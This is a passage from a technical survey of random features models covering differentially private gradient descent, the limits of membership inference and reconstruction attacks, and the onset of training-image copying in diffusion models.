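Without clipping, the equation is linear. It describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull proportional to the distance from a centre. Its average path is exactly gradient descent without noise, and the deviations from this path are Gaussian. Along an eigenvector of (2/n)ΦᵀΦ with eigenvalue h, the deviation at the end has variance

Σ²(1 − e^(−2hτ))/(2h),

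which is never more than Σ²τ. The private model is thus the sum of an ordinary model that stopped at time τ and a Gaussian vector with mean zero, and one can study the two parts separately.

#### The gap that allows early stopping

The eigenvalues of K determine how fast each part of the training labels is fitted. In the simplified form from the wide-model analysis, with μ₀ = 0,

K/p ≈ μ₁²XXᵀ/d + μ⋆²I.

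When n is much larger than d and the inputs vary equally in all directions, XXᵀ/d has d nonzero eigenvalues, all near n/d. K therefore has d large eigenvalues of about p(μ₁²n/d + μ⋆²) and n − d small ones of about pμ⋆². The gap between the two groups grows in proportion to n/d.

The training error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−2λt/n). Suppose a model with tanh activation is trained on data the size of CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072 and n = 50,000), with inputs that vary equally in all directions. If training stops at time 5d/p, about 2.5% of the error remains in the d fast directions, which correspond to the linear function, but more than 98% remains in the slow ones.

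The interpolator θ* also fits the slow directions, through narrow spikes at the training points, but a model without these spikes has nearly the same test error. Bombari and Mondelli bound the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs by order d/n + n/d^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors.

The assumption on the data matters because, if the inputs hardly varied in some directions, some of the d large eigenvalues would be much smaller, and training would stop before the model had learned the linear function along those directions. Without the condition μ₂ = 0, the quadratic part would complicate the gap by adding one more eigenvalue of order pn/d, because the squared correlations between inputs are all positive. The cubic part contributes off-diagonal entries to K/p of size about d^(−3/2). Even if all n entries in a row had the same sign, they would add up to n/d^(3/2), the quantity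 under the last square root in the theorem.

### How p cancels

The noise in the parameters changes the output at x by a Gaussian amount whose variance is at most

‖φ(Vx)‖²Σ²τ = ‖φ(Vx)‖² · 32C²τ² log(1/δ)/(n²ε²),

after inserting Σ = 2Cσ/n and σ² = 8τ log(1/δ)/ε². Leaving out powers of log n, the choices in the proof are C = √p and τ = d/p. The squared length of the features is of order p. The three factors that depend on the width are then

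p · C² · τ² = p · p · d²/p² = d²,

and the variance of the output noise is of order d² log(1/δ)/(n²ε²).

Wider models have larger gradient norms, so they need a larger clipping length and get more noise in each coordinate per unit of time. But they also learn faster, because the d fast directions converge at a rate of about 2μ₁²p/d. Doubling the width p therefore halves the training time. With shorter training, noise accumulates for less time, and privacy also requires less noise.

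The older expectation holds for the parameters themselves. For a tanh model with p = 2.5 billion, ε = 4 and δ = 1/n on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, setting C = √p and τ = d/p gives a noise vector of length up to about 0.29 at the end of training. The shortest weight vector that expresses a linear function of power 1 has length √(d/(pμ₁²)), or about 0.002, so the noise may be more than 100 times as long as the useful part. The output is still usable because the useful weights line up with the features of new inputs, while the noise, a random vector in 2.5 billion dimensions, is almost perpendicular to them. The noise in the output has a standard deviation of at most about 0.18.

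The theorem's first term is d/(nε), the square root of this variance up to logarithms, because the proof bounds the difference in test error using the typical difference in outputs. This bound is conservative because, when no clipping occurs, zero-mean noise raises the expected squared error only by its variance. Up to logarithms, that variance is d²/(n²ε²), which is much smaller than d/(nε) when both are below one.

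Setting C so high that no gradients are clipped simplifies the proof but adds more noise at every step. In *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates*, Bombari, Luo and colleagues (2025) avoid this for linear regression by following the training path even when clipping shortens ordinary gradients. With a smaller C and a decreasing step size, they reach an error of order d/n + d²/(n²ρ²), where ρ is a related privacy parameter. No private algorithm can achieve a better order. The corresponding calculation has not yet been done for random features.

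### Surplus samples

The result depends on having more samples than the task needs. The error plateaus when the number of samples is between d and d^(3/2), and ordinary gradient descent reaches most of its accuracy on this plateau with a number of samples proportional to d. Further samples improve θ* little, but they reduce the accuracy lost to privacy.

The reason is visible in least squares, where the weights of n samples in their own predictions add up to d, the number of coefficients, so the average weight is d/n. If d = 10,000 and n = 200,000, changing a typical label by 1 changes the prediction for that sample by 0.05. Noise of roughly 0.05/ε, multiplied by a factor that depends on δ, can hide this change. Doubling the number of samples halves ε for the same output noise.

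An interpolator cannot use the surplus in this way because it fits every label exactly, so each sample has weight 1 in its own prediction, however large n is. Stopping early reduces this weight to about d/n, and the noise then hides the remaining weight.

Bombari and Mondelli expect private training to nearly match ordinary gradient descent on later plateaus too, where n is between dˡ and dˡ⁺¹. Near a step between plateaus, the error of ordinary gradient descent drops sharply, and it is unclear whether the error of private training can drop as fast. Extra samples there still improve the fit, so fewer are left to offset the noise added for privacy.

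### The bound at real sizes

Bombari and Mondelli mention CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, as datasets with n between d and d^(3/2). The table gives the three terms of the bound at ε = 1, with all constants set to one and logarithms omitted. The last column gives the width the theorem requires, n².

| Dataset | d | n | d/(nε) | √(d/n) | √(n/d^(3/2)) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
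| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 50,000 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 2.5 billion |
| ImageNet | 90,000 | 1.3 million | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1.7 trillion |
| MNIST | 784 | 50,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.51 | 2.5 billion |

For CIFAR-10 the terms add up to 0.85. With labels of +1 and −1, always predicting zero has an error of 1, so a gap of 0.85 would be almost no guarantee. MNIST falls outside the range because it has too many samples for its dimension.

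More data would not make the bound useful, because the second term falls as n grows while the third rises. Their sum is smallest at n = d^(5/4), where it equals 2/d^(1/8). For d = 3,072, that is still 0.73. Reducing it to 0.1 would require inputs with about 26 billion coordinates.

With the logarithms included, the result gives no useful guarantee at these sizes. If δ = 1/n, the first term for CIFAR-10 rises from 0.06 to about 30,000. The number of samples also fails both of its limits, because it would have to be above d·log²d, which is about 198,000, and below d^(3/2)/log³d, which is about 330. With constants of one, the lower limit drops below the upper one only when d exceeds about 3 × 10¹⁵. Photographs are also poorly conditioned, because they vary mostly along a few directions.

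The theorem therefore describes behaviour in the limit. It shows that the accuracy lost to privacy need not depend on the number of parameters, but it can't guarantee the accuracy of any actual model. The noise calculation gives a more useful estimate. For tanh features and a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with C = √p, τ = d/p and δ = 1/n, the output noise has a variance of at most about 0.5 at ε = 1 and 0.03 at ε = 4. A variance of 0.5 would reduce accuracy seriously, while 0.03 would reduce it only slightly.

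In simulations, private training does better than the bound guarantees. Bombari and Mondelli trained tanh models with ε = 4 on 2,000 Gaussian inputs with d = 100, labelled by the sign of a linear function. The test loss of the private models fell steadily as p grew and levelled off close to that of ordinary gradient descent. In this setup n is twice d^(3/2), and the tuning experiments at this size used about 40,000 features, not the 4 million that n² would require. On MNIST, the accuracy of a two-layer ReLU network trained with DP-GD also rose with width and then stayed level. The claim about width thus seems to hold well beyond the conditions of the proof, at least when one tunes the training settings.

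### Why the attacks do not contradict the theorem

Tan and colleagues proved that membership inference becomes easier as an overparameterised linear regression model gains parameters, and Iurada and colleagues recovered whole training sets from wide RF models. The theorem on private training requires p to be at least of order n². When n exceeds d, this is more than dn, so the theorem applies at widths where reconstruction from θ* is possible.

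The attacks on the exact interpolator don't rule out accurate private training, because DP-GD returns different parameters. Two models of the same size can have nearly the same test error but differ greatly in what they reveal about their training data. The spikes in θ* expose the training set, and DP-GD stops before they have grown much.

Differential privacy limits every membership attack, including those by someone who knows the label and all the other samples. For any (ε, δ)-private algorithm, the attacker's advantage is at most

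(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

For DP-GD one can say more, since the noise is Gaussian. In the worst case, telling two adjacent datasets apart is as hard as telling apart two Gaussian distributions with variance one whose means differ by ε/√(8 log(1/δ)). With δ = 1/50,000, the two limits are:

| ε | Advantage, any private algorithm | Advantage, DP-GD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 0.46 | at most 0.04 |
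| 2 | at most 0.76 | at most 0.09 |
| 4 | at most 0.96 | at most 0.17 |
| 8 | at most 0.999 | at most 0.33 |

An attacker who knows the label can reach an advantage of 1 against the noiseless interpolator. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* uses a similar conversion for models trained on medical data, and calculates the limit on an attack's success from the privacy properties of the noise.

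The same guarantee limits how well an attacker can reconstruct a single record. Suppose an attacker knows all the other samples and has narrowed the last one down to 1,000 equally likely candidates. A blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. With ε = 1 and negligible δ, seeing the parameters can raise this to at most 0.27%.

Early stopping alone would not provide this protection. Without noise, gradient descent started from zero returns a weighted sum of the training feature vectors no matter when it stops, so the equations behind the reconstruction attack still hold, as they do with a ridge penalty. With the noise in DP-GD, these equations no longer hold, because nearly all of the noise lies outside the n-dimensional space that the training features span.

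Liao, Needell and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Random Feature Model*, add noise after training instead. They compute the minimum-norm interpolator, perturb its parameters, and prove a bound on the resulting test error. The noise must scale with the largest shift that one sample can cause in θ*. That shift can be very large, for example when two nearly identical inputs have different labels and only huge weights can fit both. DP-GD does not need to bound this shift, because clipping limits each sample's effect at every step.

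## Setting the clipping, noise and stopping time

The proof for private training also gives values for the settings of DP-GD. Leaving out powers of log n, they are

C = √p, ηT = d/p and σ = √(8ηT log(1/δ))/ε.

The data owner chooses ε and δ, and the last formula then determines the noise. This leaves only the clipping length C and the training time ηT to tune.

### The rules at one set of sizes

Bombari and Mondelli tested their rules on tanh models with d = 100, n = 2,000, ε = 4, δ = 1/n and up to tens of thousands of features. For p = 40,000 the rules give the values below. The last column includes the factor of log²n, about 58, that appears in the theorem for both C and ηT.

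| Setting | Without logarithms | With log²n |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping length C | 200 | 11,600 |
| Training time ηT | 0.0025 | 0.14 |
| Noise level σ | 0.097 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation of output noise, at most | 0.12 | 400 |

The labels are +1 and −1, so the values with logarithms would overwhelm the signal. The rules show how the settings should change with p and d, but one has to find the constants by experiment.

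A rough calculation narrows the search. If training stops at d/p, about 48% of the initial error in the linear part of the target remains. More time reduces this error, but the output noise variance can grow with the square of the training time. For labels given by the sign of a linear function, and ignoring clipping, the two costs are:

| Training time | Error from stopping early | Output noise variance, at most |
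|---|---|---|
| d/p | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 2d/p | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3d/p | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 5d/p | under 0.001 | 0.37 |

The sum is lowest near 2d/p. The true optimum is somewhat later because gradient descent undoes part of the noise, an effect not included in the last column.

### Transferring settings between widths

In the experiment, test loss had its usual peak at p = n for models trained by ordinary gradient descent, but no peak for the private models, whose training stops early.

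Bombari and Mondelli then fixed C at 0.5√p and varied the number of steps. Wider models reached their lowest test loss sooner. When they plotted the loss against ηTp/d instead of T, the curves for different widths coincided. One can therefore find the best training time on a small model and rescale it. If the best time is 0.05 for 4,000 features, it should be about 0.005 for 40,000.

This saves computation and can also reduce privacy loss. The guarantee for DP-GD covers one training run, and every further run on the same records reveals a little more about them. A search over many settings therefore has to count towards the privacy budget unless it uses public or synthetic data.

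### Clipping against the number of steps

A grid search at p = 40,000 varied C and T together, with the noise adjusted each time to keep ε = 4. It produced four regions:

| | C well below √p | C well above √p |
|---|---|---|
| **Many steps** | Low loss: each step is short, but there are enough of them | High loss: the noise is too large |
| **Few steps** | Loss near 1, as before training: the model has hardly moved | High loss: the noise is larger than the gradients require |

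In the formulas, the noise that accumulates in the parameters is proportional to C·ηT. When C is small enough to shorten every gradient, the distance the parameters can move is also proportional to C·ηT, so halving C and doubling the number of steps changes neither the progress nor the noise. Once C exceeds the length of the gradients, raising it further adds noise without speeding up training. Setting C too low is therefore safer than setting it too high, provided one can run the extra steps.

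With C = 0.5√p, clipping is heavy. At p = 40,000, the tanh features of an input have a length of about 125, so with labels of ±1 every gradient has a length of about 250 at the start of training, and clipping shortens it to 100. The proof uses the larger C, which includes the factor log²n, and shows that with high probability no gradient is clipped. The analysis of linear regression by Bombari and colleagues covers heavy clipping and avoids the extra logarithmic factors that come from such a large C.

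These sizes are outside the theorem's range because n is above d^(3/2) and p is below n². The condition on ε also fails, since ε/√log(1/δ) is 1.5 here but must be much larger than d·log⁵n/n, which is about 1,270. The privacy guarantee still holds because it needs none of these conditions, but the accuracy is an experimental finding that the theorem does not cover.

### Two-layer networks on MNIST

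Bombari and Mondelli repeated the tests on two-layer ReLU networks, training both layers on 50,000 MNIST digits with ε = 1. Test accuracy rose with width until the networks had about 100,000 parameters, then stayed level up to about 10 million. With C fixed at 1, the best number of steps again fell as the networks grew. A grid search at a hidden width of 1,000 showed the same four regions.

As the number of samples increased at this width, ordinary training improved quickly and then levelled off, while private training was poor at first and caught up later. This fits the idea that the surplus samples offset the noise in private training.

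Almost every assumption fails here. MNIST has too many samples for its dimension, and a network of width 1,000 has under a million parameters, while the theorem would require 2.5 billion. The activation is ReLU, the loss is cross-entropy, and the first layer is trained. The tests support the qualitative advice that wider networks need fewer steps and that small clipping lengths are safe, but they do not show that the best stopping time is proportional to d/p for such networks, and the choice C = 1 does not follow the √p rule.

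### Adding noise once, after training

Liao and colleagues train an RF model privately without DP-GD by adding noise to the finished minimum-norm interpolator. Their method needs no clipping length or stopping time, and any fast solver can compute the interpolator. With 10,000 features on a dataset of medical costs, an iterative solver took 0.08 seconds and a standard pseudoinverse routine took 2.44 seconds, with the same test errors.

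The difficulty is knowing how much noise to add. Liao and colleagues assume that the whole vector of labels has length at most 1 and bound the shift from changing one sample by

2/√(p(1 − 2κ)),

where κ measures how far the feature vectors are from perpendicular. The bound holds with high probability for random data, but differential privacy has to hold for every pair of adjacent datasets. The privacy proof is therefore incomplete for the worst case.

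The bound shrinks as p grows, but the prediction sums the noise from all p features. These two effects cancel, so adding features does not reduce the privacy noise in the output. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the printed formulas give output noise with a mean square of at least 94 at any width. In the experiments on medical costs, where the labels lie between 0 and 1, the test error fell from 0.39 with 2,000 features to 0.11 with 10,000. Errors that small are not possible with noise of the stated size, so these results are weak evidence for the method.

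A practical advantage of the approach is that its features, complex waves, have the same total length for every input. Noise in the parameters therefore disturbs predictions equally for all groups of people, whereas in linear regression it disturbs them more for people with larger inputs. Adding noise at the end is the better choice when a worst-case bound on the shift is available. A ridge penalty can provide this bound if the inputs and labels are bounded.

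### Using fewer features

When the task allows a small model, *Optimal differentially private kernel learning with random projection* offers a stronger guarantee. The method draws random functions from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the chosen kernel, and uses their values at x as features. It then computes the two averages used in ridge regression, one over the products of pairs of features and one over the products of features with labels. It adds noise to both averages before solving the regression.

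Suppose the kernel's weights fall like k^(−α), as in the power laws used earlier. The extra error from privacy is then of order

(nε)^(−2α/(2α+1)).

A matching lower bound shows that no private algorithm can improve this exponent by more than an arbitrarily small amount. For random Fourier features, the cosine features of Rahimi and Recht, the general guarantee is (nε)^(−2/3). With α = 8, n = 100,000 and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, the extra error from privacy is about 0.00002, compared with 0.0005 for Fourier features. The method needs about 4 features to reach its best rate, compared with the roughly 2,200 that Fourier features may need.

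In simulations with 100,000 samples, random projection had lower test error over most of the range of ε for α = 8 and α = 10, but not for α = 4. Its features have no fixed upper limit, so it must add more noise at the start, and the slower decay at α = 4 leaves it less able to make up for that noise. It also did better over most of the range of ε when trained on 10,000 samples to predict the year songs were released.

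Random projection is therefore the natural choice when the kernel is known in advance and its weights fall quickly. It is a poor choice for very wide models, which DP-GD can handle, because the matrix of feature products has p² entries and all of them need noise.

### Predicting the error before training

Predicting the test error throughout private training helps in choosing the step size and the noise. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies ridge regression trained by noisy stochastic gradient descent that uses each sample once, one per step. In high dimensions, the test error follows a predictable curve, which is the sum of the error of noiseless gradient flow, a contribution from the random choice of samples and a contribution from the privacy noise. With d = 1,000 and n = 1,500, single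 training runs stayed close to the calculated curves at three noise levels.

The method does not clip gradients, so the usual privacy proof does not apply. Lin and colleagues instead calculate the privacy loss of a continuous random process that approximates the training, and they conjecture that the process and the training have the same distribution in high dimensions. Bombari and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee privacy for the algorithm itself. The approximation also counts the random sampling of the data as noise, while differential privacy has to hold for fixed datasets.

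The curves are therefore suitable for planning but not for certifying a model that will be published. For linear regression, the equations of Bombari and colleagues are better because they account for clipping when predicting the test error, and the algorithm they describe has a proven guarantee.

### Do larger models help?

Bombari and Mondelli recount that in 2022, De and colleagues found that the accuracy of private training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet improved with model size, even without public data for pre-training. Many practitioners had expected small models to work best. Getting this result required a careful search over the training settings, which may explain why earlier comparisons had favoured small models.

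For language models, the best model size depends on what is held fixed. In 2025, McKenna and colleagues at Google fitted scaling laws to private training and found that, for a given amount of computation, the best choice is a much smaller model and much larger batches than without privacy. A batch is the group of samples used in one step. Private training adds noise to the sum of their gradients, so the noise affects the average less as the batch grows. A larger model needs more computation per sample, which leaves less for large batches.

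Google used these laws to train VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model that it released in September 2025 with a privacy guarantee of ε = 2. The guarantee covers single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it does not protect a fact that appears in many sequences. Google reported that VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier.

This is compatible with the RF theorem, which assumes unlimited computation and uses all n samples at every step, whatever the width. Extra parameters need not harm private training in themselves, but under a fixed computing budget they leave less computation for large batches.

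### A lower limit on the noise

A result from January 2026 shows how little noise training in batches can get away with. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, studied DP-SGD, the usual version of DP-GD with batches. Training shuffles the data, splits it into M batches and uses each once. Noise with standard deviation C·s is added to each batch's sum of clipped gradients. If

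s < 1/√(2 ln M),

some attacker has a membership advantage of at least about

½(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390 and the threshold is 0.29. Below that threshold, the advantage is at least 0.44. If each sample instead joins each batch independently at random, this lower bound is multiplied by about 0.63. The threshold falls slowly as the dataset grows, and is still 0.17 for 5.8 billion samples in batches of 256.

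The proof constructs a simple attack in which the attacker subtracts everyone else's gradients from each update, leaving only noise in every batch except the one that contained the target. The target's gradient adds 1/s to that batch's value, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The largest of M standard Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln M), so when 1/s is larger than this, the target's batch tends to have the largest value.

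This attacker sees every noisy update and knows the batch sizes and the sum of the other clipped gradients in each batch. The target's gradient must also reach the clipping length. These are standard worst-case assumptions in differential privacy, but few real attackers know this much.

Ertan and van Dijk also measured how noise at the threshold affects accuracy. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 43.4% for an image network trained on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes over the data, and from 91.4% to 82.6% for a text classifier with 136 million parameters. They had chosen the optimiser settings for training without noise and retuned only the clipping length, so better tuning might recover some of the lost accuracy.

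The batch size matters at least as much. With four batches of 12,500 instead of 390 batches of 128, the threshold rises from 0.29 to 0.60, but the noise in the average gradient falls by a factor of about 47. DP-GD uses the largest possible batch, taking all the samples at every step. In the example with n = 2,000 and ε = 4, training for 100 steps needs noise of about 39 times the clipping length at each step. This is far above the threshold, but the model can still predict well because the steps are small and each averages over all the samples.

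The lower bound does not apply to an attacker who sees only the final model. Lin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, for convex losses, the privacy loss against such an attacker can level off instead of growing with every step.

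## Applying the method to image generators that copy their training data

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data almost exactly. They are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images by least-squares regression. The random features calculations therefore apply with few changes. These calculations show how training time, width and the amount of data determine whether a generator produces new images or copies.

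### Removing noise as a regression

Training mixes an image x, whose pixels have a variance of about one, with Gaussian noise ξ:

x̃ = √(1 − σ²)·x + σξ.

The network receives x̃ and the noise level σ, and learns to predict ξ, or equivalently x, by minimising the squared error. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little of it at a time until σ is close to zero.

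Under squared loss, the best prediction of x is its average given x̃. For a finite training set, this is a weighted average of the training images, in which xᵢ has a weight proportional to exp(−‖x̃ − √(1 − σ²)·xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)). If the images have 1,024 independent pixels and σ² = 0.5, the image that x̃ came from has about e¹⁰²⁴ times the weight of a typical other image, so the optimal denoiser returns it. Generation with this denoiser always ends at a training image unless n grows exponentially with d, so a generator can produce new images only because its training stops short of the optimum.

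*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) studies an RF model with d outputs, one per pixel. The outputs share p frozen features, and each has its own p trained weights. The model therefore has pd trained weights in total, but the relevant comparison is still between p and n. The training images are Gaussian vectors with independent coordinates, and each noise level has its own model. The best denoiser for this distribution multiplies x̃ by √(1 − σ²), which is a linear function, so the model needs the nonlinear part of its features only to memorise individual training images.

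### Two groups of eigenvalues

Averaging φφᵀ over all training images and noise draws gives a p × p matrix whose eigenvalues set the speed of training. When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the matrix has d eigenvalues of order p/d, which belong to the linear function. About n more are of order p/n and belong to features that distinguish the training images from one another. The remaining eigenvalues affect neither the training loss nor the test loss.

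Larger eigenvalues again mean faster training. At a fixed noise level, the model therefore learns the distribution in a time that does not depend on the number of training images, n, and begins to store individual images after a time that grows in proportion to n. This second time grows with n because each image contributes only 1/n of the average loss. Between the two times, the training and test losses are nearly equal, and one can stop training before the model stores individual images.

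More precisely, the slow group starts at

s² + v²(√(p/n) − 1)²,

where v² is the part of the curved power μ⋆² that two noisy versions of the same image share, and s² is the rest. For p much larger than n this is about v²p/n, which gives the linear growth. Bonnaire and colleagues derived the spectrum from Gaussian equivalence and the replica method, so the result is not fully rigorous. In simulations with d = 100, the two losses separated at the predicted times.

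### The stopping window in trained networks

Bonnaire and colleagues then trained U-Nets, a standard architecture for diffusion models, on up to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With 4 million parameters, image quality peaked after about 100,000 steps regardless of the number of training images. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, which is 150,000 steps for 512 images and 10 million for 32,768. These figures imply that with fewer than about 330 training images, copies would appear before image quality peaked.

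Wider networks reached both stages sooner. Both times were roughly inversely proportional to width, so the smallest dataset with a safe window hardly changed. The networks had between 1 and 16 million parameters, which is too narrow a range to settle the effect of size.

The copying time still grew in proportion to n when the researchers used the whole dataset at every step, so that each image came up equally often whatever the size of the dataset. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that a network copies an image once it has seen it often enough and takes longer with a larger dataset because each image comes up less often.

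Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) found the same growth in copying time in much larger networks in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. Their image models had about 500 million parameters and were trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. By the end of training, between 1% and 100% of the generated images were copies, depending on n. The model trained on 16,384 photographs produced good images and no copies when they stopped it at the point where its training and validation losses separated. The copying time was also proportional to n for a text diffusion model with 165 million parameters.

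In another of their experiments, two models were trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces and then generated images from the same starting noise. The images were nearly identical until the models began copying, after which each model's images became more like its own training set. Before copying began, the models had evidently learned features of the distribution that did not depend on which faces they were trained on.

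Stopping training early enough avoids copies, but the images are good only if there is enough training data. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from an artificial grammar whose rules take about 4,096 examples to learn. A model trained on 256 strings produced grammatical strings only when it copied, while one trained on 16,384 learned the grammar well before it began copying.

Early stopping also gives no guarantee comparable to differential privacy. The copy test detects only near-exact copies among the images generated for the test. If an image appears ten times in the training data, it has ten times the usual weight in the loss, so the model should memorise it about ten times sooner than the average image.

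### Training to the end

*Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2026) calculates the errors of the same model when fully trained with a very small ridge penalty. The errors depend on m, the number of noise draws per image, as well as on p and n. In practice, each pass over the data uses fresh noise, so m is the number of passes.

| | One noise draw per image | Many noise draws per image |
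|---|---|---|
| **p below n** | Generalises | Generalises better |
| **p above n** | Test error falls again after a peak at p = n, with no sign of copying | Test error rises steeply and the model copies |

With one draw per image, the task is ordinary regression on n noisy examples, and the usual double descent appears. With unlimited draws, the test error at low noise is at least a hundred times larger.

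In *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, Kim and Lee (2026) explain why many draws do so much harm. Near a training image xᵢ, the correct output is xᵢ whatever the noise, so the model fits best if its output there does not depend on x̃. But the linear part of an RF model is the same everywhere, so if it stops depending on x̃ near the training images, it also does so near new ones. The model reproduces the training images only through the narrow spikes of its curved part. An infinitely wide denoiser therefore outputs roughly zero, the average image, for every new noisy image. At σ = 0.1 its squared error per pixel is about 1, compared with 0.01 for the best denoiser.

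To observe copying directly, George and colleagues started the RF generator from noisy versions of training images. With 50 noise draws, a large share of the runs returned to a training image when p was above n, and none did when p was below n. This shows that runs started near a training image can end in a copy, but not how often runs started from pure noise would. In U-Nets trained on pictures of clothing, copying increased with the ratio of parameters to images and, for overparameterised networks, with m.

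Real training uses more than one draw but not infinitely many. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues solved the model for any finite m in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026). The test loss starts to rise at about p = n whatever m is, but its peak moves to p = nm, where the number of weights, pd, equals the number of equations, nmd. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and a typical 2,000 passes, the peak would be at 100 million features. An overparameterised RF model of any ordinary size would therefore be in the range where the test loss is still rising and copying has already begun.

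A well-chosen ridge penalty removes the rise and the peak, so the test loss falls steadily as p grows. Early stopping had the same effect on the test loss of U-Nets, but their image quality still got worse over part of the range of model sizes. With early stopping, more noise draws also improved the images. Large models and many passes are therefore harmful only without regularisation.

### Generators that follow a condition

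Most image generators work from a condition, such as a caption or a low-resolution picture. Kim and Lee study the case in which every training image has its own condition and users supply new ones. In their model, the condition is a vector that determines part of the image, and the rest is random. A good generator has to match both the average image for a condition and the variation around it.

Above p = n, a wider model predicts the average better, but the variety of its outputs falls below the true level. Kim and Lee call this malign generalisation. At infinite width, the model predicts the average as accurately as a ridge regression of the image on the condition, and the variety disappears. This happens because, as described above, the linear part no longer reacts to the noisy image, so only the condition affects the output.

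The test loss does not always reveal this problem. When the condition determines most of the image, the loss falls again beyond p = n, as in ordinary double descent, because the better average lowers the loss by more than the lost variety raises it.

Kim and Lee also trained U-Nets to enlarge face pictures to 32 × 32 pixels. Given a new 8 × 8 picture, the network produced a plausible new face, but almost the same one in all four attempts. Given an 8 × 8 picture from the training set, it returned the training image. With 2 × 2 pictures, which contain much less information, the results varied for both new and training pictures. The loss of variety could be worse than an occasional copy for someone who uses the spread of the generated images to judge uncertainty, because the spread would greatly understate it.

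They conclude that more informative conditions lead to copying at smaller widths. This depends partly on how one defines copying, because even a perfect generator will produce something close to a training image if the condition reveals most of it. When one compares the training loss with that of the best possible denoiser, the effect in the RF model disappears if the condition shows part of the image without noise, but remains if the condition is a noisy version of the whole image.

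### Do linearised networks behave differently?

Favero and colleagues agree that copying time grows in proportion to n, but they dispute that random features show how it depends on the noise level. They compare them with the linearised networks of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model. By their calculation, the copying time at low noise is at least of order

n/σ² for random features and n/σ for the NTK of a ReLU network.

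To copy an image, the model has to learn a pull towards it from every side, within a distance of about σ. Pulls from opposite sides have opposite signs, so the part of the kernel that is constant over this small region cancels. The rest depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance r, which is in proportion to r² for random features and to r for the ReLU NTK, which has a sharp peak at r = 0. At σ = 0.1, ignoring constants, the training time needed to copy an image is 100n for random features and 10n for the NTK. The RF model would therefore overestimate the linearised network's safe window by a factor of ten, and this factor grows as σ shrinks.

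Their simulations support the second formula for networks. A ReLU network with 8,192 hidden neurons, trained on 128 points in 64 dimensions, began to overfit after a time proportional to 1/σ, both when its initial weights kept it close to the linear approximation and when they allowed its features to change. They ran no matching simulation with random features, so only the calculation supports the exponent of 2.

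Other evidence suggests that the basic picture does not depend on frozen features. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, found the same two groups of eigenvalues in the NTK model, in its convolutional version and in U-Nets far from the linear approximation. Penalising only the slow group suppressed copying in the U-Nets, which is good evidence that this group causes it.

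Their formula for the NTK also complicates the dispute, because with many noise draws per image it gives a copying time of order n/σ², the scaling that Favero and colleagues assign to random features. One of the two calculations fixes the dimension and makes the noise much smaller than the distance between images, while the other fixes the noise and lets the dimension grow. The exponent may therefore depend on the dimension and noise level as well as on the type of model. Measuring both models over a range of σ and d would help settle this.

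Overfitting and copying may also begin at different times. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) studies the linearised case in high dimensions, where the training loss vanishes after a time polynomial in d, but the model reproduces training images only after a time that grows faster than any polynomial in d. Between these two times, the model generates neither the true distribution nor the training set. Bonnaire and colleagues also saw a delay between overfitting and copying in their U-Nets, but both times grew in proportion to n. Stopping training when the validation loss starts to rise is therefore cautious, because the loss rises before the first copies appear.

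To choose a stopping time for a large training set, one can measure the copying time on smaller sets and scale it up. This does not require knowing the exponent of σ, because the noise levels stay the same when the dataset grows. Favero and colleagues measured copying times on CIFAR-10 sets of at most 2,048 images, and their prediction for 16,384 images was within 12% of the measured time.

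## What a model with frozen features cannot learn

The main objection to the random features model is that its first layer never adapts to the task. Training can only reweight features that were fixed in advance. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of predicting the angle at which a face is turned. Two faces at the same angle can have very different pixels, so a fixed pixel-based similarity measure treats them as unrelated. A network that trains its early layers can learn to give them similar representations.

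### A single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved the objection as a theorem. The function to be learned is a single ReLU neuron, max(w*ᵀx + b*, 0), with Gaussian inputs. This is easy for a trained network because gradient descent on a single neuron can learn it.

A model with frozen features can fail to learn even a linear target. Suppose the target is uᵀx, where u is a unit vector in d dimensions, and the features are p < d random linear functions vᵢᵀx. The model can only produce weight vectors in the p-dimensional subspace spanned by the vᵢ, which contains on average a fraction p/d of u's squared length. With d = 100 and p = 50, the model misses half of u's squared length on average, whereas a single trained feature could represent the target exactly.

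For the ReLU neuron, the theorem covers every w* of length d³. It states that for some bias b*, a squared error below 1/50 requires

p · max|θᵢ| ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴),

with high probability, where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest weight must therefore grow exponentially with d. The features can even be deep networks, as long as they start with a random linear layer. The proof has four steps:

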